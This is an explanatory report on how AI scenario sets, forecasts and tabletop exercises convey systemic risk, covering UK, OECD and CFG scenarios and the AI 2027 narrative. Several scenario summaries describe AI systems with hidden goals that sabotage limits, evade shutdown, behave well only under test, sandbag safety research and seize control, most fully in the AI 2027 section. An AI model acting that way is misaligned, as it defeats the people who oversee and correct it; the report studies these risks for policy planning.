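# Scenarios and Exercises for Communicating Systemic Risks from Advanced AI

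## What are AI scenarios, and what is a systemic risk?

An AI scenario is a structured account of how the future could unfold as artificial intelligence (AI) advances. The future it describes is meant to be possible, but not necessarily likely. Governments, research institutes, AI companies and campaign groups write scenarios, and some also run exercises in which people act out a future crisis around a table. Much of this work concerns systemic risk, which in its broad sense means the risk of harm to a whole society or to the institutions that hold it together. For example, clerical jobs could disappear faster than people can retrain, or many banks' trading programs could sell at once and start a crash. American defence analysts were already writing scenarios about nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and oil company planners took up the practice two decades later.

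### One future, told three ways

Suppose AI takes over most office work. A scenario writer would tell this as a story. In 2027 a few large insurers hand routine claims to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and their costs fall. Rivals follow because they cannot match the prices. By 2029 banks, accountants and town halls have done the same, and hardly anyone hires graduates for desk jobs. Tax receipts fall while benefit claims rise, and most of the profit goes to technology companies abroad. This example is invented, but the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a similar story called Transformation Economy.

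A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that Britain will have fewer than half as many clerical workers at the end of 2030 as in 2026 (this figure is also invented). Such a forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common measure, counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtracts the probability, and squares the difference, so lower scores are better. The 20% forecast would score 0.64 if the number of clerical workers fell by more than half and 0.04 if it did not. A person who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. The story about the insurers cannot be scored this way because its author gave it no probability. The Government Office for Science likewise put the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its work.

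In an exercise, a facilitator might tell a dozen people that they are ministers and advisers in March 2029. Clerical unemployment has doubled since the autumn, two mortgage lenders have just reported a jump in arrears, and the group has an hour to agree on a response. The facilitator's story ends at the crisis, and the players decide what happens next. RAND, an American research organisation, runs games like this. Rich Girven of RAND says it held 52 two-hour sessions in a year, each on one of nine crises, with economic disruption among the subjects, and that the goal is preparedness, not prediction.

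The three versions provide different information. The story describes a mechanism, price competition between insurers, that a reader can examine and dispute. The forecast describes no mechanism, but its author commits to a probability. The exercise shows an observer how particular people behave under pressure with poor information, though another dozen players might well have acted differently.

Work on AI futures mostly takes one of three forms. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that span the main uncertainties; the British set has five, from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration. In *Polyscene*, a paper on automating the method, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) stress that the scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case. They also hold that a plausible scenario is one that can happen, even if it is not likely.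 A single-path narrative follows one course of events in detail. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts multi-branch sets with "What 2026 looks like", a one-timeline story that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo later co-wrote AI 2027, the best-known narrative of this form. A tabletop exercise is a role-play, usually with participants whose jobs resemble the parts they play. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten RAND exercises about an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

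### Two meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Economists who studied the bank runs of the 1930s saw local failures bring down banks that had done nothing unusual, and they needed a name for the danger to the whole system rather than to any one bank. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the idea from there through the 2008 crisis, after which the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz described systemic risk as the probability of cumulative losses from an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

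Applied to AI, this first meaning covers harm that spreads through connected institutions, even when nothing malfunctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no single bank's decision caused the same crisis, and that many of the choices behind it were reasonable individually. Similarly, each insurer in the story above saves money with software that works as intended. The damage comes later, when former clerks miss mortgage payments, lenders tighten credit, the treasury loses revenue and voters look for someone to blame. The same pattern occurs in security when each state or company cuts corners on safety because it fears that a rival will get ahead.

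Hacker and colleagues find four features that recur in definitions across several fields: the scale of the harm, its collective character (the loss exceeds the sum of individual losses), the chance that it is irreversible, and a complexity that lets it cascade in ways nobody fully foresees. They then describe four ways such harm could start with AI. One widely used model could carry the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Several models with similar training data could fail together, as when trading systems sell together in a falling market. A social media platform could amplify a model's output. A police force or a court could entrench old patterns of discrimination by building a model into its routine decisions. Their scheme is wider than most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advice from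 nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, separates systemic risks from malicious use and malfunctions, and includes only labour markets and human autonomy under that heading.

The second meaning is legal and narrower. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point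 operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

A harm can fit one meaning and not the other. If the insurers had automated their claims with cheap models well behind the frontier, the clerks would still have lost their jobs, but the harm would hardly be specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object to the legal definition on this ground. They argue that research on finance located systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, whereas the Act locates it in the properties of single models. The Act's preamble, however, is closer to the finance research. Recital 110 lists disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes and economic security, and an event that could "lead to a chain reaction" affecting a city or an entire field of activity. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, concludes that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain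 legal category. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other definitions in Article 3 but not the definition of systemic risk. The wording matters to scenario writers because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to write scenarios for systemic risks in the legal sense.

### Why such risks are hard to convey

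Harm from mass automation would be harder to identify than harm from a plane crash, which has a known date, place and death toll, and a cause that investigators can usually determine. Mass automation would consist of thousands of separate decisions by employers, and a graduate who failed to find work could not tell whether AI was the reason. The harm would show up first in statistics, and ambiguously. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Readers could take these findings as reassuring or as an early sign of wider disruption.

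Researchers who study systemic risk in other fields describe the same obstacles. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* lists among them delayed and non-linear causes, effects that cross borders and so blur accountability, and many actors who may shift risk onto one another. Other obstacles come from how audiences think about risk. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *Why Systemic Risks Are Often Underestimated* (2021) summarises work by Pia-Johanna Schweizer, Robert Goble and Ortwin Renn, who found that people judge danger partly by memories handed down from earlier generations, which are a poor guide to new hazards. People also tend to take scientific uncertainty as a sign that the research is unfinished, and to doubt that anything they do will matter while everyone else carries on as before.

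Schweizer and colleagues recommend that scientists explain such risks through comprehensible narratives, simulations and games, which closely describes the work on AI. Their main example was climate change, where a scientist who tells a story about 2050 can point to a long temperature record. No country has yet automated most of its office work, so a story about that rests far more on its author's assumptions. The Safety Report calls the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma", because early action may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A scenario gives officials something specific to debate in the meantime, but it adds no data, and a vivid story can make a poorly supported assumption convincing.

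### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of possible outcomes, or even on what the possible outcomes are. An insurer, by contrast, does not know which houses will burn next year but knows roughly how many. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* divides the disagreement into three parts: how the system works, what probabilities to assign to its key variables, and how to value the possible results. Office automation involves all three. Economists dispute whether new jobs will replace the old ones, which depends on how the system works. They also do not agree on the probabilities of faster or slower change. Even people who agreed on both could disagree about whether higher output makes up for lower wages.

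Forecasters have tried to narrow the gap, with limited success. They usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points out that many of the largest AI questions have no similar events to count. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the forecasting site Metaculus earned a Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 0.207, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. In a long tournament on existential risks, domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) exchanged thousands of forecasts over several months. The experts still ended with much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters, and neither group persuaded the other.

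People turn to scenarios in this situation. A planner asks how a decision would fare in each of several futures, rather than which future will arrive. For example, in the British scenario called Augmented Growth, AI creates many new roles, and a national retraining scheme can prepare people to fill them. In Transformation Economy, firms need people for few tasks, and the same scheme trains clerks for jobs that do not exist. A minister can see from this that the scheme depends on AI creating new jobs, without having to decide how likely each scenario is.

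Scenario planning still requires judgements of probability. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone must then judge which group is more likely. It therefore recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, partly as a way to discover which questions are worth forecasting. More data seems able to resolve some of the uncertainty about AI, although the Government Office for Science holds that data can resolve risk but not uncertainty. The office replaced its first set of scenarios, from 2023, largely because later observations had made them out of date. It cites measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show that the length of software tasks leading models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Data settled some of the open questions, but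 those about control, jobs and geopolitics remained open.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

Herman Kahn is usually credited with founding the scenario method. According to the magazine strategy+business, Kahn was a young analyst at RAND in the late 1940s when he told brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He had no record of past nuclear wars on which to base calculations. Kahn and a colleague, Anthony Wiener, later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causal processes and decision points. This definition still fits most AI scenarios.

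Business took up the idea through Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners had relied on five-year forecasts from a computer model that predicted steady expansion. Such forecasts work while the future resembles the present. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, complained that they fail when major shifts make whole strategies obsolete, and *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) places this complaint at the centre of the company's change of method. In 1967 Wack and another Shell planner, Ted Newland, joined an exercise that Kahn ran at the Hudson Institute, looking ahead to the year 2000. It produced two scenarios. In the first, which Shell called the Belle Epoque, free trade prevailed and growth continued. In the second, the "world of internal contradictions", oil producers restricted supply, Western governments intervened, and the oil majors declined.

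Shell wrote further scenarios in the early 1970s, before the oil embargo of 1973. In the 1980s Wack claimed in the *Harvard Business Review* that the scenarios had let Shell foresee the price rise, and the story made the method famous. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, treats the claim as part of a myth built by Wack and a disciple, Peter Schwartz. The claim also calls for caution because Shell's scenarios ranged from a supply crisis to no crisis at all, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, and a set that wide will include something close to the truth whatever happens. Shell could fairly say that its managers had already thought through a disruption when one arrived.

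Consultants spread the technique among multinationals, and AI researchers then borrowed it. Early AI scenarios were simple. The economist Anton Korinek, for instance, compared three futures that differed only in when AI would match general human abilities: in about five years, in about twenty, or not soon enough to disrupt business as usual. The British government's first set followed in 2023, with contributions from more than 70 experts. RAND, where Kahn had started, now runs games about AI crises.

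### What a scenario is for

People write scenarios for at least four purposes, often more than one at a time. One is to warn, by describing a harm and a believable route to it so that people take the danger seriously. Another is to explore, which calls for a range of futures, including dull and pleasant ones. A third is to test a policy, as in the retraining example. A fourth is to persuade an audience to adopt a view or course of action that the author already favours.

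A scenario's purpose determines how to read it. The Government Office for Science built its scenarios mainly for exploring and testing, so they assume no policy intervention by the UK government. A department can then add its own policy and see what changes. Anyone who read the scenarios as a forecast would be too pessimistic, since the Office says that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

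Scenario authors are least likely to declare their purpose when it is persuasion. Shell's planners circulated their first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, the scenarios also served to convince managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role, when producer countries and environmentalists were both describing oil as a limited resource. These purposes give readers reason to ask which futures the planners left out, though they don't make the scenarios false.

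What counts as success also depends on a scenario's purpose. If a government reads a story about mass automation, changes its tax and welfare rules, and the crisis never comes, the story has failed as a prediction but may have succeeded as a warning. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the warning worked or the danger was never real.

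## How are sets of alternative AI futures built?

To avoid writing several versions of the future they already have in mind, teams that build scenario sets start by listing critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course nobody knows. They then write down contrasting ways each factor could develop. Every combination of these is a candidate future. They discard the combinations that make no sense, pick a handful of the rest and turn those into stories.

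### From 27 questions to five stories

The British government built its first set quickly in 2023 because it wanted the results for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began with 27 narrow questions, such as whether computing power would run short and how the public would feel about AI. The office used desk research and workshops to group these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people and businesses use it, and whether countries cooperate or come into conflict.

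For each uncertainty, the team wrote two outcomes for 2030, both plausible and extreme. On access, for example, either large technology companies own most systems and control their use, or start-ups and open-source developers run many systems of their own. The office admitted that limiting each uncertainty to two outcomes was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but this kept the number of combinations small. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, while three outcomes each would have given 243.

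The team then tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting enough. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than expected. In "AI 'Wild West'", many moderately capable systems are in circulation and misuse overwhelms the authorities. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a few technology firms automate work. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source models lead to both accidents and misuse. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a company launches a system that seems able to do almost anything and passes every agreed safety check, though nobody is sure that the checks work.

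The experts voted for futures that they thought could happen and were worth discussing. They were not voting on likelihood, so the final five are not necessarily more probable than the eight that were left out.

### How a consistency check works

The technique for discarding combinations is called general morphological analysis. Analysts compare outcomes two at a time, which is easier than judging a whole future at once. In an invented example, one uncertainty is how many firms use AI and another is how many office workers lose their jobs to it. Analysts would cross out the pair "few firms use AI" and "AI has replaced most office workers", because a firm cannot replace its workers with software it does not use. If the set has five uncertainties with two outcomes each, crossing out this pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each go either way (2<sup>3</sup>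 = 8). Analysts would keep the pair "most firms use AI" and "few office workers lose their jobs", since firms might use AI to produce more with the same staff.

Checking pairs of answers instead of full combinations saves more work as the number of uncertainties grows. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of answers. Checking pairs also makes the reasoning easier to dispute, because a critic can explain why a particular excluded pair should be restored.

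Some of CFG's exclusions deserve that treatment. CFG ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China in any world where AI has not automated AI research, because it reasoned that governments would be unlikely to make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This exclusion removes 128 of the 512 combinations, but unlike the insurer example, it is a guess about politics. Governments have started arms races over weapons that a rival turned out not to have, and they could do so again over AI.

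CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download a very powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. It accepted that such a future was plausible, but considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. A reader who sees only the finished set could easily conclude that open release of powerful models leads to disaster, not knowing that CFG chose to leave out a plausible alternative.

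### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science published its second set in June 2026, working with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It kept the method and most of the uncertainties. The main change was to separate labour displacement from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. The aim was to keep readers from confusing how widely firms use AI with what happens to jobs.

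The office also placed each uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 5. The 2023 team had chosen its scenarios by their extremes and used such scores only to describe them afterwards. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and the office chose among them using research, expert judgement and themes from the first set. The ends of each scale mark what is plausible in 2030 rather than absolute limits, so even a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026.

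| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores summarize the stories and are not measurements. The office is not entirely consistent in assigning them, giving Slow Burn a 3 for access in the story itself but a 2 in a comparison with the first set.

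The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, progress accelerates because AI has automated AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

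Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes. The 2023 scenarios excluded new UK policy, and most of the office's experts thought good outcomes would need government action, so the office left out any largely favourable future. The 2026 team wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities. In Augmented Growth, humans remain involved in most tasks, unemployment stays stable, wages rise, and allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents.

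Take-Off merges two of the old scenarios, and the merger removed some of the reader's uncertainty. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, neither the evaluators nor the reader could tell whether the system was behaving well in general or only under test. In Take-Off, the characters are still deceived, but the office tells the reader outright that the leading system has hidden goals and is sabotaging efforts to limit it. This makes the danger easier to grasp, but the older version put the reader closer to the position of a real official, who would have to act without knowing whether the system could be trusted.

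### Two scenarios of systemic harm

Open Frontier shows how much damage AI could do even if progress slows. Businesses find that cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do most of what they need. In 2028 the valuations of the leading developers fall and set off a wider market correction, and cuts in investment hold back safety research. Prices stay low and smaller countries depend less on American suppliers, which the office counts as benefits. But anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Criminal groups and hostile states run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and attacks disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown. Western regulators can do little, because Chinese models have become the default in much of the world. Each firm's choice of a cheaper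 model is sensible, but the combined effect of these choices is harmful.

In Transformation Economy the technology mostly works as intended, and the scenario scores 4 for security. Two American companies supply the leading systems, and an AI worker costs much less than a human one. From 2029 most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new work, often for lower pay. Displaced workers spend less, and the fall in demand cancels almost all the growth AI should have brought. As in the story of the insurers, much of the profit goes abroad, and tax receipts fall while welfare costs rise. Firms also stop hiring beginners, so they run short of experts as the older generation retires. AI has made legal drafting and similar work nearly effortless, and institutions cannot keep up with what people send them. AI becomes the decisive issue in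 politics.

Readers can follow each step in this chain and ask where a policy might break it. Working out why one scenario goes worse than another is harder. Slow Burn has the same capability score as Open Frontier, but in Slow Burn defences generally keep pace with attackers. This suggests the office believes that capability alone does not determine the damage. However, the two scenarios differ on all five other scores, so the comparison cannot show whether open access, weaker security or something else makes the difference. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score and differ on everything else. To isolate a cause, the office would have had to change one factor at a time, which would have made the scenarios much more alike.

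The set also omits a future in which few organisations adopt highly capable AI. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use of AI, but acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this.

### What the public made of the first set

In 2023 the Government Office for Science, with support from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the five scenarios with members of the public. The researchers wanted to know how plausible people found each scenario, what risks and opportunities they saw, which elements they felt strongly about, and what might lead to a better future. The office said it had run the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked, and the experts it spoke to thought a large public dialogue would still be needed.

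Participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors, such as how capable AI became. They held government and regulators responsible for the safe use of AI and for protecting jobs. They expected organisations that use AI to follow the rules and behave ethically. They found the risks tangible and easy to imagine, but the main opportunities were harder to grasp and value.

This last finding could reflect how people generally think about AI. It could also be partly a product of the material, since the office had written five difficult futures and deliberately left out the favourable ones. Repeating the exercise with the 2026 set, which includes Augmented Growth, would help separate the two explanations.

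### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, made a much narrower set. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The team interviewed nine technical experts, reviewed the research literature and extended existing trends to 2030.

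Hobbs and colleagues describe each trajectory using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities such as language, creativity and the handling of physical objects. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems were at 2 or 3 on all nine. They also estimate the longest software tasks that AI could complete in more than half of attempts by mid-2030, measuring a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. Finally, they match each trajectory with a technology that once followed a similar path. The table below includes three of the nine indicators.

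| Trajectory | Language | Problem solving | Physical manipulation | Software task, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 days | Computing power of chips |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 4 | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

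These anchors make the trajectories easy to check. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that, if progress stalled, the length of software tasks AI could complete would level off at twice what it was then. By February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, METR's figure had reached about 12 hours, already above the lowest trajectory's level for 2030. Slow Burn's claim that AI "causes less disruption than expected" can't be checked this way because it has no number to compare with events.

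The paper sets out the evidence for and against each trajectory, which the British office does not do for each of its scenarios. The paper adds eight variants for cases where abilities improve unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", for instance, systems reason well but cannot retain anything new they learn on the job, so they fail at work that depends on it.

The OECD scenarios don't describe effects on people or institutions, such as firms cutting staff or hospitals under cyberattack, so they cannot convey a systemic risk by themselves. A labour ministry could start from the Progress Continues scenario, but would have to work out the effect on employment itself. The OECD paper therefore suits readers who already have a question about society and need a range of technical assumptions to test it against.

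### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

CFG's *The future of AI* lies between the British and OECD designs. Its five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) vary mainly in whether AI research done by AI brings rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control development. Each opens with a list of assumptions, proceeds in steps of a few months to a year or so, and then splits into two endings.

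In Plateau, progress slows as developers run out of good training data. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes its future on one very large training run. In the first ending, the run yields only modest gains, technology shares crash, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool that people have time to get used to. In the second, the run succeeds. A rival soon matches the new system and releases its model openly with protections against tampering. Outsiders break those protections in December 2027. Ransomware then cripples retailers, logistics networks and town halls, and trust in digital news erodes. Governments hurriedly ban the open release of large models, but they cannot recall the ones already online.

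The fork shows how a future could depend on a single event, which is difficult to show in a set of separate worlds. It can also mislead readers into thinking that technical success leads to chaos and technical failure to calm, although the harm in the second ending also depends on the rival's decision to publish and on officials who ignored warnings. Big AI forks differently. The United States restricts open models in both of its endings. In one, a European company builds a competitive alternative. In the other, American firms suspend their services in the EU during a dispute over regulation, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running.

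Some of these forks came from disagreement among reviewers. CFG consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, excluding people with direct industry ties. Its draft of Arms Race assumed that competition between states would end in open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff was more realistic. CFG included both endings, so readers can see where the experts disagreed.

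The Centre for Future Generations dropped job loss from its core questions because it considered job loss a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. The British office made labour displacement a separate critical uncertainty, so two futures with equally capable AI can have very different labour markets. The British choice seems better for explaining systemic risk, since the same technology can do more or less harm depending on how employers and institutions use it.

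### Reading a set without likelihoods

None of the three teams says how likely its scenarios are. The Government Office for Science regards AI as a case of deep uncertainty, and the design of its five scenarios would also make probabilities hard to interpret. The scenarios can overlap, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. For example, the real 2030 could combine the cheap open models of Open Frontier with the job losses of Transformation Economy, or the world could move from one scenario into another. The scenarios also assume no new UK policy, so the office does not expect any of them to occur exactly as described.

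Hobbs and colleagues also think the uncertainty is too great to assign likelihoods to scenarios. CFG considered doing so but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that lead to it.

One objection to such sets is that readers will supply the missing probabilities themselves, and do it badly. For example, they might treat every scenario as equally likely. With the British set, this gives a 20% chance that AI progress takes off, because one scenario in five describes it. With the OECD set, the chance is 25%. With CFG's, it is 60%, because AI greatly speeds up its own development in three of its five scenarios (Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off). The three sets define acceleration slightly differently and cover slightly different years, but most of the gap comes from editorial decisions about how many scenarios to write.

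Readers may also settle on the middle scenario as the sensible one. In the British set, the third of five scenarios is Augmented Growth, which is also the most comfortable. A busy official could plan for it and feel moderate, though nothing in the method makes it the most likely. The OECD set has an even number of scenarios and so no single middle, but readers may still favor the two in between, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. These two matched the answers when Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what performance they expected in 2030. However, the experts had little confidence in their predictions and considered a much wider range plausible. The middle can therefore be a reasonable guess but a poor basis for a plan if the outcomes at the edges would do far more harm.

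Scenario writers can fairly reply that they ask readers to give every scenario equal attention without assuming all are equally likely, since an unlikely scenario can expose a weak policy as well as a likely one can. But choosing between policies requires some idea of the odds, as Convergence Analysis concedes, and users of the scenarios have begun to make that judgment. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British set, it assumed that AI would be advanced and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

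## How does a single detailed story present AI risk?

A single-path narrative describes one future in detail, while a scenario set outlines several so that readers can compare them. In *AI 2027*, a single-path narrative published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, an American company hands its research over to AI systems that turn out to have goals of their own. In one of the two endings, almost everyone is dead by the end of 2030.

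### Who wrote AI 2027, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. In his 2021 story "What 2026 looks like", he anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, worked full-time with him on the new story. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

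AI 2027 took more than a year to write. Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he wrote most of the first version himself in early 2024. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the whole draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For later years they relied more on judgement, because AI in the story starts to speed up its own development and the old trends no longer apply. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts.

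### The plot

The main company is OpenBrain, a made-up name that avoids singling out a real firm. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain builds AI that is good at AI research and uses each system to develop the next. The AI R&D multiplier measures how much the AI speeds up progress on algorithms. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

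| Date in the story | Leading system | AI R&D multiplier | Situation at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI helps with coding but needs close management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | The company keeps its best system to itself |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI has fully automated coding |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most human researchers have nothing useful to add |
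| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | AI is better at AI research than any human |

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and after that DeepCent stays within a few months of OpenBrain. OpenBrain's training is subtly flawed because it rewards success at difficult tasks but can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-3 therefore learns to produce work that looks good. Agent-4 goes further and works against the company. Its monitors catch it when they add random noise to it and find that it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been underperforming on purpose.

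The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a joint committee with the company. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and DeepCent is two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4, and senior officials come to depend on its advice. During 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other, let AI direct the building of robots and factories in special zones. In 2029 they agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared one, unaware that both rivals are hostile and have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 the shared AI releases biological weapons.

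In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to make the switch and cannot be sure the new method will work, but the method succeeds. The two countries again make a deal over their AIs, and this time only the Chinese AI is hostile. Lifland warns that even this ending may leave a great deal of power in a few hands.

### The year in the title

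The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode) for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the chance would reach 50% only at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically all intellectual work as well as people) was 2027 when work on the story began and 2028 by publication. Lifland's median for the earlier milestone of a superhuman coder was 2030.

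The gap comes partly from the team's method, which Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, describes as going step by step and imagining the most plausible next step. The AI Futures Project has explained that this method leaves out events that are individually unlikely. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step includes none of them, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%. A story made of likely steps therefore moves faster than its authors expect the world to move. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more strange events, though critics would have objected to each of them.

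Many readers took the title literally. Lifland says it drew more attention to the date than the team had expected, and that some people were annoyed to find that 2027 was not the median forecast. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that a year or two remained. He replied that the group had always given probabilities spread over several years, and the reader answered that plenty of others had got the same impression. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the group added a note near the top of the page explaining that 2027 had been its modal (most likely) year.

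The misunderstanding was unfortunate because the argument hardly depends on the date. The group has since said that much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, and that the speed of the takeoff (the period in which AI accelerates its own development) matters more.

### What the storytelling makes clear and what it hides

The dates in AI 2027 help a reader grasp how fast AI advances in the scenario. In the race ending, the first superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task follows nine months later, in December. An official can work out how many committee meetings fit into that time, and how many would take place before anyone outside the company knew what was happening. But AI 2027 also says, in a box that the reader has to open, that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. The year's events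 could take five years, which a government might well cope with, or about ten weeks, which would leave it almost no chance.

Named actors make it clear who would have to act. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* describes how sceptics often respond to abstract warnings by saying that people would simply intervene. AI 2027 addresses this objection by specifying that the people who could intervene are ten members of a committee who believe that stopping would hand the future to China. A drawback is that the story makes an assumption about the industry look like background detail. OpenBrain's American competitors trail by three to nine months and barely affect the plot. The rivalry with DeepCent also gives readers a conventional enemy. According to *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, people have broadly taken the story as a warning about competition with China rather than about companies developing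 AI too carelessly.

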